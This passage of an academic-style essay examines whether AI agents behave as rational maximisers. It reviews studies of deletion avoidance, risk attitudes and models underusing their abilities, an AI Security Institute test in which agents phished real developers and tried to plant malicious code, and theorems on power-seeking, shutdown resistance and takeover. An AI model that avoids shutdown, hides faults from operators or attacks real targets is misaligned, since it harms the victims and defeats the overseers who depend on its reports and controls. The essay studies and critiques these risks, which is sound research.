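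Erratic responses are better evidence of inconsistency. In 22 of the combinations, the rate at which the model picked its main option moved irregularly as the rating rose. But a single reversal between neighbouring ratings could put a combination in this group. With 50 plays at each rating, the observed rate will typically differ from a true rate of 50% by about seven percentage points through chance. GPT-4o's response to capability restrictions changed by 90 percentage points across the scale but still counted as a weak trade-off because the curve was uneven.

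The researchers also tried to separate two possible motives for avoiding deletion. A model might avoid it only because a deleted model can't score in later rounds, so they ran the game again with a line saying that this was the final round. This removes the strategic reason but leaves any dislike of deletion in place. The responses did not fit the strategic explanation, although the test was fairly crude, with only ten plays at each rating. This part of the study is still the closest to the explanatory reading, because the two motives no longer predict the same choice.

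### Risk and arithmetic

Newer models look more consistent. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (November 2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues offered models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens had no value outside the game. The amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the sure amount is its certainty equivalent. The gamble yields 10 tokens on average, so a model that maximises its average number of tokens takes the gamble over a sure 9 but has no reason to prefer it to a sure 10. The researchers therefore treated a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 as risk neutral.

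Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers then reworded the question in 68 ways that should not affect a real preference. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved under most of these changes. Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. Its certainty equivalent shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the researchers presented all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

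Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value, and half of 20 is 10 however the question is phrased. They found that older models came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason in writing first or compare all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier. If they are right, the explanatory reading is true of these choices only in a limited sense, because the calculation that produces them is about numbers in the prompt and doesn't require the model to want tokens.

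In one of the more realistic scenarios, an AI system has to choose between two sets of rules. Under one, it may make 34 of every 100 decisions without human review. Under the other, it has an even chance of being allowed 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averages 45 and took it. Claude Opus 5 chose the certain option even when it allowed only 14 decisions, and wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake.

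Opus 5 is strongly risk averse here on the benchmark's scale, but its stated reason is that it doesn't want what the gamble offers. The researchers acknowledge that they have not separated a model's attitude to risk from how much it values the prize, and that a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its choice. It would also be rash to infer that the other two models want autonomy, because they may have maximised the number they were given regardless of what it measured.

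The researchers also varied who would receive the tokens. These are the certainty equivalents for four of their nine models:

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Opus 5 and Kimi K3 are more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. This is consistent with rationality, since people tend to dislike risk and an agent acting for them should take that into account. It is also consistent with rationality for a model's caution to change with the stakes. With dollars instead of tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but it would accept about $9.2 million for certain in place of one worth $10 million on average. A utility function on which each extra dollar matters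 less than the last can fit that pattern. However, someone who tested the model on small sums and assumed it would always maximise expected dollars would be wrong about large ones.

Every gamble in the benchmark had even odds, so the benchmark could not detect the Allais pattern, in which people's choices change when the probabilities are scaled down. The researchers do not claim that a model's choices between lotteries predict what it will do as an agent with tools.

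### Whether models use the abilities they have

When an agent does a job badly, it may lack the ability or it may not have tried. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by comparing a model's score on a task with the score it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

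In one task, a model was given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was off by a random amount, typically about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated which two blocks an agent with those errors would choose.

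Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a model measures blocks well enough to average 17 but actually averages 16. Its goal-directedness is 1/2. A model that measures less well and could average only 16 scores 1 if it also averages 16.

On a task that involved measuring blocks, most of the eight models performed worse than their abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfall may have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its performance, but still not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order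 on four different tasks, which suggests that comparing a model's performance with its abilities captures a fairly stable trait.

These scores are useful on the idealising reading because they show how wrong a modeller would be to assume that a model does its best at every task it receives. They don't show that the models were inconsistent. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short, and a model that weighs accuracy against brevity could be right, given those goals, to stop after one measurement. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

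Even a perfect score would not establish which goal a system has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goal may perform well because doing so is useful to it, and argues for examining internal representations as well as behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the results of their own actions. We can't infer much about the agents of late 2026 from the scores.

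### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how models go wrong when they do. A model might make the same mistake every time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or a different mistake each time. They borrowed a standard split from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency between attempts, calculated as variance divided by error. Suppose an AI inspector in the brake factory makes four attempts at choosing the size of a recall, and the right size is 3.

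| Attempts | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 3, 5, 3, 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1, 5, 1, 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

An inspector that always answers 4 might be using a gauge that reads too high, or it might want larger recalls than the owner does. An inspector that alternates between 1 and 5 doesn't seem to be aiming at any particular wrong size.

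Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from mid-2025 or earlier. They usually had each model attempt each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and multiple-choice questions about AI risk, such as whether the model wants to survive. For the software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

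On all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might have explained the rise. The researchers therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

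The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bias fell faster than variance as these networks grew.

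Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent. If squared bias is 0.04 and variance is 0.06, averaging four independent attempts leaves the bias unchanged and cuts the variance to 0.015, so error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, falls from 60% to 27%. An agent can't use this method for actions it can't undo, such as permanently deleting a file.

Like the fitted utilities, this tests the idealising reading. If most of a model's errors come from variance, a modeller would do better to assume the model has the right goal and add random error, as we did with the worker who sometimes picked a recall at random. Assuming a single wrong goal will not predict those errors.

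### Disputes over the measure

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance and squared bias both fall. Suppose a model has an error of 0.40, made up of 0.10 variance and 0.30 squared bias. Its error-incoherence is 25%. Its successor has an error of 0.10, made up of 0.06 variance and 0.04 squared bias, so its error-incoherence is 60%. The successor is more accurate and its answers vary less from one attempt to the next, even though its error-incoherence has more than doubled.

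RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, supported this point with the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. The model would be extremely "incoherent" by this standard, but he did not find that reassuring. He also complained that the paper's abstract stressed cases where larger models were less consistent, even though consistency stayed level or improved with size in most experiments.

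Two of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's post. One agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for a measure of whether errors match across attempts, and that some of the writing had overstated what followed for alignment. The other defended the findings and said he would prefer a model whose remaining errors are inconsistent, since it would not pursue the same wrong goal each time. On size, he pointed out that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison linked greater intelligence to less consistent errors. However, those two were the toy experiment with the bowl and a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. The evidence from real language models was mixed. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent in their summary, and treat the effect of length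 as their most robust finding.

Bias is also a poor measure of whether a system has the wrong goal. RobertM observed that the small networks in the bowl experiment missed the target through lack of ability, with no sign that they were aiming elsewhere. A similar problem arises with multiple-choice questions, where the paper's main method of splitting the error uses logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to each answer. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in half its attempts and 0.1 in the other half. Its average is 50%, so it favours neither option overall. Yet bias makes up 58% of its error, because bias measures how far that average is from certainty about the right answer.

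Variance can serve a single goal. In rock, paper, scissors, the safest strategy against a clever opponent is to choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that a measure of this kind would count such a player as heavily incoherent however well she played. This objection has little bearing on the results for science questions, which have one right answer and give a model no reason to vary, or for software tasks, where two different programs that pass the same tests count as the same. It matters more for the open-ended safety questions, where the researchers had no right answer to compare responses with and measured how much a model's answers varied in meaning.

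The objection is strongest for an agent with a hidden aim. Suppose an AI inspector wants to hide a faulty part from its operators. On Monday it leaves the part out of its report, on Tuesday it blames the gauge, and on Wednesday it files the report where nobody will look. Its conduct is all variance if we record what it did, but perfectly consistent if we record whether the operators learned of the fault. As with utility functions, whether the inspector counts as consistent depends on how we describe the outcomes. Hägele and colleagues accept that their method needs a well-defined target and is of limited use for studying hidden objectives.

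Two other critics questioned the explanation of the findings. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the effect of reasoning length may come from the questions. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to reach only one or two of the available answers, while a long chain can reach any of them, whichever model is used. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

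*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that a single ratio covers failures with different causes. A model may lose track of an instruction it received thousands of words earlier, never look for information it needed, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post suggests repeating an instruction just before the decision. If the error disappears, the model had lost track of the instruction, whereas if it disappears when the model gets a chance to ask for more information, the model had not looked for what it needed. Nobody seems to have run these tests on the paper's data, but the explanatory reading needs tests like these because each one changes a suspected cause.

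### What models answer and what they do

All these studies used questions or small tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, observed less controlled behaviour in a test. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models that had access to the internet. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with its safeguards against misuse disabled. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to get it approved. It also sent phishing emails to real developers, as The Record reported.

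Suppose researchers had asked the same agent, in a separate conversation, whether planting malicious code in a stranger's project would be harmful, and it had said yes.

This is not necessarily inconsistent, since a person can believe that an act is harmful and do it anyway because she wants the result. An expected utility maximiser that cared a great deal about the challenge and very little about strangers would both give the answer and carry out the attack. Such a case would, however, undermine the practice of predicting conduct from answers. If Mazeika and colleagues had asked this model to choose between a world with the attack and a world without it, it might well have chosen the world without.

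An agent may also attack a real target because it does not believe that the target is real. Anthropic investigated a set of cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The first is a fault in belief and the second a fault in what the model cares about. Either could lead to an attack on a real person, so the attack alone does not show which fault caused it. The same difficulty arose with the agent that chose between two medical treatments, whose choices fitted different pairs of beliefs and goals. To tell the two faults apart, researchers could give an agent better evidence that its target is real and see whether it stops, but an agent that dismisses such evidence may keep attacking regardless of what it cares about.

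All the attacks the institute recorded came from one challenge, and ten runs out of 122 are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen elsewhere. The institute asked readers to interpret the incident cautiously.

If a single set of preferences guided everything a model does, a change to those preferences should show up in all its behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues reported a similar effect. They altered a model's political preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly and found that the change carried over to new scenarios.

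If a model's answers to new policy questions are consistent with its earlier answers, this is limited evidence that it has a single set of preferences, because the new questions are similar to the old ones. A week of work as an agent differs much more from a conversation about honesty. A worker who came to care about honesty would report cracks, admit her own mistakes and refuse to backdate an inspection. Developers who have trained a model to report cracks honestly would have to check whether it still backdates inspections to find out whether it is like her.

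## What threat models assume about AI agents

An AI inspector that reports cracks but backdates inspections could cost a factory a lot of money. Many people who study AI risk fear a much worse outcome, in which AI agents take control away from humanity. The best-known argument for expecting this starts from what would be useful to an agent with almost any goal, and relies very little on how existing systems behave.

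### From goals to power

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them. For example, such systems would try to improve themselves, and in doing so would clarify their goals until they represented them as utility functions.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off, and more again if it has extra computers. Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence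 could be paired with almost any final goal. We therefore can't assume that a very intelligent machine would share our values, and a machine that didn't might take what it needed from us.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are prominent current defenders of the argument. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers train AI systems without designing their goals. They claim that a system that becomes good at hard tasks through training will behave as though it wants things, and that what it wants will probably be strange and incompatible with human survival.

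The argument has several premises, which depend on the rationality assumption to different degrees.

| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers will build AI agents that pursue goals over long periods. | Competent pursuit of some goal |
| 2. Power would help an agent to achieve most goals. | A claim about what power can do, whatever the agent is like |
| 3. Many agents will therefore pursue power. | Competent pursuit, and goals for which power is worth its cost |
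| 4. Some will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. | A claim about which goals are likely; for modest goals, exact maximisation as well |
| 5. Nobody will stop them. | Competent pursuit over many steps |

Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the second premise needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If an agent is already certain to achieve its goal, extra computers don't raise its chances, and it is unclear whether they promote the goal.

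Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders move too quickly from the second premise to the third, and from the third to the fourth. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that the drawbacks of pursuing something matter even to an agent without scruples. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he would rather keep the time it would take than have the money. Some people reply that a superintelligent machine could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so people who say this are already assuming something about the machine's desires.

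Whether an AI agent that maximises expected utility would take control from people depends heavily on its goal. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 1 and has a 90% chance of finishing it by honest means. Taking control of its operators' computers would raise the chance to 99%, so control is worth 0.09 to the agent. If it also values leaving people in control at 0.1, it will leave them alone. Now suppose a second agent values each unit it produces at 1, without limit, and control would let it produce a million units instead of one. Even if it valued leaving people in control at 1,000, it would still take control. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping".

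The assumption that an agent maximises exactly matters most when its goal is modest. Bostrom points out that an agent wanting only to make 32 paperclips might still seek unlimited resources, because it could always use them to check its count again. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the batch, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. An exact maximiser with no other use for its resources will keep checking for ever. An agent satisfied with 99.99% certainty will stop after two checks. Even an exact maximiser will stop after four if it loses a millionth of the paperclips' value with each check. Bostrom accepts this limit on his argument, since he says that the agent must face no relevant drawback.

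Much of the argument works without assuming that the agent is perfectly rational. Suppose a takeover has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that gets each step right half the time will succeed about once in a million attempts, but one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 36% of attempts. Bostrom says that an agent may have no reason to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs if nobody is likely to exploit them. Defenders of the argument therefore don't need coherence arguments, although a sound one would help them.

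Goal preservation may depend more heavily on the theory of rationality than other supposedly convergent goals do. Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals from change, because an agent that stops wanting paperclips will make fewer of them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires this. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it is hard to identify a moment when the agent fails to pursue something it wants. An expected utility maximiser that judges the future by its present utilities will usually protect them. But judging the future this way is a further assumption, beyond the assumption that the agent is competent at pursuing what it currently wants.

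The fourth premise also needs evidence about training. Developers can reward the wrong thing. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry learned to put a bucket over its head. Agents can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen, but even a system that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned, and he thinks no known case comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs. He expects systems that have learned from text on nearly every subject to do better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

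That exchange is weak evidence of how a system would act. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could understand morality perfectly without caring about it. The agents that attacked real targets in the AI Security Institute's test could presumably have explained why such attacks are wrong. Still, Thorstad is right that evidence of some misalignment is not evidence that systems are as misaligned as the threat models assume.

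### The power-seeking theorems

Most attempts to prove that agents tend to seek power build on a model by Alex Turner. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments most goals favour keeping options open. Turner later argued that trained systems need not pursue reward.

Suppose an agent must choose between a left-hand path that leads only to shutdown and a right-hand path that leads to a room where it can count sand, draw maps or play chess for ever. We know nothing about its goals, so we treat each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be the one it likes best. A maximiser goes left only if it likes shutdown best, so it goes right with a probability of 0.75.

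Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to the four outcomes and consider every way of shuffling those rewards, so they do not have to assume that each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. If the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to hand them out. The agent goes left in the six where shutdown gets the 4, and right in the other 18. Whatever the starting rewards, at least as many shufflings favour going right as favour going left, which is the sense of "most" in the theorem.

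The power of a position is defined, roughly, as the average reward a perfect agent could obtain from there, across the goals it might have. Suppose we draw the reward for each outcome uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept the one reward drawn for it, which averages 1/2. The room has a power of 3/4, because the agent can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4.

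The theorems also apply to much larger environments. In one Pac-Man position, a player who goes left dies and enters a single "game over" state, but one who goes elsewhere can still reach thousands of states. For most ways of assigning rewards to those states, a player who wants the highest long-run average reward should stay alive, even though most of those assignments are unrelated to the game's usual score.

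Turner and colleagues assume that the agent always finds its best plan. We can relax this assumption in the way we did for the delegation model. Suppose the agent ignores its goal at the fork with probability *e* and tosses a coin. The probability that it goes right is then

(1 − *e*) × 0.75 + *e* × 0.5 = 0.75 − 0.25*e*.

This stays above one half unless the agent always chooses by coin toss, so the tendency persists even when the agent makes many errors. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour.

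The assumption about goals is much more fragile. Suppose training makes shutdown the agent's favourite outcome with probability *q*. An agent that makes no errors then turns right with probability 1 − *q*, however many outcomes lie in that direction.

| Chance that shutdown is the favourite | Goes right, no random choices | Goes right, 20% random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
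| 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 99% | 1% | 11% |

Once *q* is above one half, the agent usually goes left, and random choices make it go right more often. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shufflings are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage dangerous behaviour. This claim about *q* is plausible, but the theorems do not estimate *q*.

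Thorstad makes the same objection with a human example. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most ways of shuffling his values would favour some crime, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a criminal. Similarly, if the room on the right offered 999 outcomes instead of three, counting favourites would raise the probability of going right from 75% to 99.9%. But if training had made shutdown the favourite with a probability of 90%, the true probability of going right would be 10% in both cases.

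He also shows that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with ten states that the agent can move between but never leave, and in each state it harmlessly counts a different sheep. Ten of the 13 outcomes now lie to the left, so the agent should go left with a probability of 10/13, or 77%. If real agents would do this, designers could easily make them safe. If agents would instead treat the ten states as one more kind of shutdown, then the number of states was not a good guide to their choices in the first place.

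The agent in Turner and colleagues' example also harms no one by moving right. They conjecture that agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. They define power as the ability to achieve goals, so it would also be useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

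### Predicting an agent with unknown goals

Gallow also starts from ignorance about the agent's goals, but his results are weaker. He imagines drawing an agent's desires at random. We expect the agent to like every outcome equally, we are as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how much it likes each one, and we learn nothing about its attitude to one outcome from its attitude to another. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one.

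This result is compatible with the figure of 75% at the fork, because the three outcomes on the right gave the agent a reason to go that way only if it could choose between them later. Suppose a lottery picks between sand, maps and chess instead. The agent then compares its liking for shutdown with its average liking for the other three outcomes, and it is equally likely to prefer either, so the probability that it goes right falls to 50%.

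Gallow finds biases towards acts that allow more choices later, towards preserving one's desires, and towards acts that leave less to chance. These biases can be small. In his example of three acts that differ in how much they leave to chance, the agent picks them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. An agent that makes itself cleverer may even leave more to chance, because it can't tell what its cleverer self will choose.

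A defender of Bostrom could fairly object that resources are useful for what an agent can do with them later, so we should not expect one-off choices to show their appeal. This objection makes the bias towards acts that leave more choices open later the most important of Gallow's results for AI risk. But having more choices is not the same as having power over people. Considering many options takes time, and other agents may resent whoever has the most. Getting rid of people could also remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

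Tarsney thinks the thesis contains some truth. He counts a position as more powerful if an agent in it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. In the simplest case, where one position offers everything that another does and more, an expected utility maximiser with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the one that offers more. Survival often fits this case, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, and so usually loses no option that its destruction would have given it.

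A stronger kind of power lets the agent take whatever lottery it would have chosen before and move a little probability from any outcome in it to any other. Every expected utility maximiser wants this power, unless it likes all outcomes equally, and will take some risk to get it. For example, an agent that expects a utility of 0.5 from its present position and 0.6 with more computing power would accept a risk of up to one in six of ending up with 0 to acquire that computing power. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power may approximate this kind of power, though he admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation.

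Most real choices involve giving up some abilities to gain others. For such choices, Tarsney proves that we cannot use any complete ranking of positions by power to predict what an agent with unknown goals is likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50%, leaving each of the others with a one-in-six chance.

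| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule one out | Expected utility if it can promote one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which position an unknown agent would choose without knowing which kind is more common.

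Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do well at almost any goal, so most maximisers would want this power unless gaining it required large sacrifices or their prospects were already excellent. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may help predict a lot about a system with a good chance of controlling the world, but little about a system that has to live among many rivals, none of which can hope for such power.

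Tarsney leaves open how far one agent's power reduces another's. In a group of friends too polite to disagree about pizza toppings, anyone can get any pizza by asking for it, so everyone has absolute power. But agents that want different things and won't give way have to compete for power. Tarsney also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

### Predictions, incentives and stress tests

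The sentence "the agent would resist shutdown" in a threat model may or may not need evidence about AI systems, depending on what the author uses it for.

On the explanatory reading, the sentence is a prediction about a particular system, based on what it wants. To support it, we need evidence that the system has a goal that shutdown would frustrate, that the goal persists over long tasks and in unfamiliar situations, and that it produces the system's behaviour. Hägele and colleagues' finding that models' errors become less consistent during longer tasks is some evidence against such persistence, at least in the models they tested. A single case of resistance to shutdown would not establish the goal, since the system might have resisted for some other reason.

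On the idealising reading, the sentence means that an agent with certain goals would have an incentive to resist if it chose well. This can be true even if no existing system has those goals. The case of the fork supports such a claim, and robustness analysis shows what the claim depends on. The agent can toss a coin at almost every fork without changing the result, so a developer who wants to know whether to worry should spend more effort estimating *q*, the chance that training produced the intended goal, than measuring how often the agent errs.

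The assumption that an agent is rational can also describe a deliberately hard case. *In Defense of Selfish Rationalism*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell (2010), defends this use in politics. Farrell concedes that selfish rationality explains large areas of behaviour poorly and that game theorists make ridiculous assumptions about people's powers of reasoning, but he values it because it lets him test political proposals under unfavourable conditions. If a plan for a fairer society would work even among people who cared only about themselves, it should also work under many other assumptions about what people are like.

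Proposals and theories can fail this test. Some economists say that people create institutions to make trade cheaper. Suppose one set of rules produces £100 and splits it equally between two parties, while another produces £80 but gives £60 to the more powerful party. A selfish party with enough power will insist on the second set. The economists' explanation therefore fails if people are as self-interested as the economists themselves assume.

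James Johnson, who had defended rational choice theory against Green and Shapiro, also came to reject the idea that such models are meant to make predictions. *What Rationality Assumption?* (Johnson 2010) calls the usual justification for them "hopelessly confused" because it supposes that researchers can test game-theoretic models directly against evidence. Johnson sees models as a way to explore concepts, by working out what follows from ideas such as conflict or bargaining power and whether those ideas fit together.

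A developer can use the assumption of rational agency in the same way to assess a safeguard. She supposes that the AI agent wants to defeat the safeguard and plans perfectly, and asks whether the safeguard would hold. If it would, she has some reason for confidence whatever the real agent wants. If it wouldn't, she has learned that the safeguard is weak, but not that any agent is likely to attack it. The exercise doesn't require real AI agents to be consistent enough to plan like this, and it isn't evidence that they are plotting.

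Some safeguards, however, work better against a perfectly rational opponent than against a less rational one. A commenter on Farrell's post observed that selfish rationalists aren't racists and know that bygones are bygones, so real people may behave worse than the model. Suppose the brake factory rechecks one in ten of a worker's inspections and fines her £1,000 if it finds that she skipped one. Skipping an inspection saves her effort worth £50, but the expected fine is £100. A calculating worker therefore never skips one, though an exhausted worker might. If a safeguard works by making misconduct unprofitable, the developer should also test it on an agent that doesn't respond to incentives.

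### Principals and much cleverer agents

Principal–agent models seem well suited to questions about AI. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might lose control of the future as they handed more decisions to AI systems whose aims only roughly matched their own. The economist Robin Hanson read this as a claim about delegation and replied that the literature on delegation did not support it. In the standard models, an agent who knows more than the principal can earn a rent, a benefit it keeps because the principal can't observe everything. Hanson saw no reason in those models to expect the principal's losses to become catastrophic just because the agent was cleverer.

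Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature in 2020 and found that it gave little support to either side. Economists had rarely modelled an agent much more intelligent than its principal. They usually assumed that the principal knew what the agent might do, even without seeing what it did, and could enforce a contract. These assumptions rule out much of what worries people about advanced AI.

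Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, challenged Hanson to name a model in which a principal of limited rationality employs a perfectly rational agent. Hanson thought such models existed, but Dai had found none in five review papers that Hanson had cited or in a wider search. The papers that came up in the discussion either limited the agent's rationality but not the principal's, as Schumacher and Thysen do, or limited both equally. The lack of a known example weakens the inference from existing models to the conclusion that cleverer agents would do their principals little harm, though it neither proves that no such model exists nor provides evidence of danger.

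The brake factory example shows why the principal's limits matter. When the owner let the worker decide but forbade recalls above 5, he lost 0.8 on average, compared with 1.2 when he decided alone. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the worker finds an option he has never thought of, such as altering the factory's records, and that he would then lose 10. His average loss from delegating becomes 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.26, so he should decide alone. He will delegate anyway, because his model omits the option that would change his mind. Hanson could fairly reply that the worker must also want to alter the records, so her intelligence alone does not cause the loss.

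### Threat models without a maximiser

An AI agent can do serious harm without pursuing any stable goal. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and each action has a one in ten million chance of permanently deleting something vital. Over a year, the chance of at least one such deletion is about 31%. A single bad action is enough to cause this kind of accident, whereas a 20-step takeover requires an agent to follow one plan throughout. To prevent such a loss, the company would gain little from studying its agents' goals and more from keeping backups.

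If models' errors become less consistent during long tasks, accidents will make up a larger share of the failures in those tasks, though they need not become more frequent. Unrelated mistakes rarely build on each other, so most accidents should be less harmful than an AI takeover. The exceptions are accidents in systems where one mistake can spread, such as a power grid.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to disaster. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in cultural life. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve us, and we will have less power to make them do so. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, for instance when companies that no longer need workers use their profits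 to influence the law.

Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI systems do most of the work and only 5% of its revenue comes from taxes on wages, it can ignore the strikers for much longer. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does exactly what its operator asks.

The gradual disempowerment threat model still assumes rationality, but in firms and governments. Its explanation is externalist, because any manager in a sufficiently competitive market would have to replace workers with cheaper machines, whatever she thought about the consequences. Like Alchian's selection argument, this explanation is therefore weaker where competition is mild. Firms with comfortable profits could keep their human workers, and a government that still had to win elections would have a reason to tax the machines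 and share the proceeds. The likelihood of gradual disempowerment depends on how strong competition will be and whether voters will keep their influence, neither of which depends on whether AI agents maximise anything.
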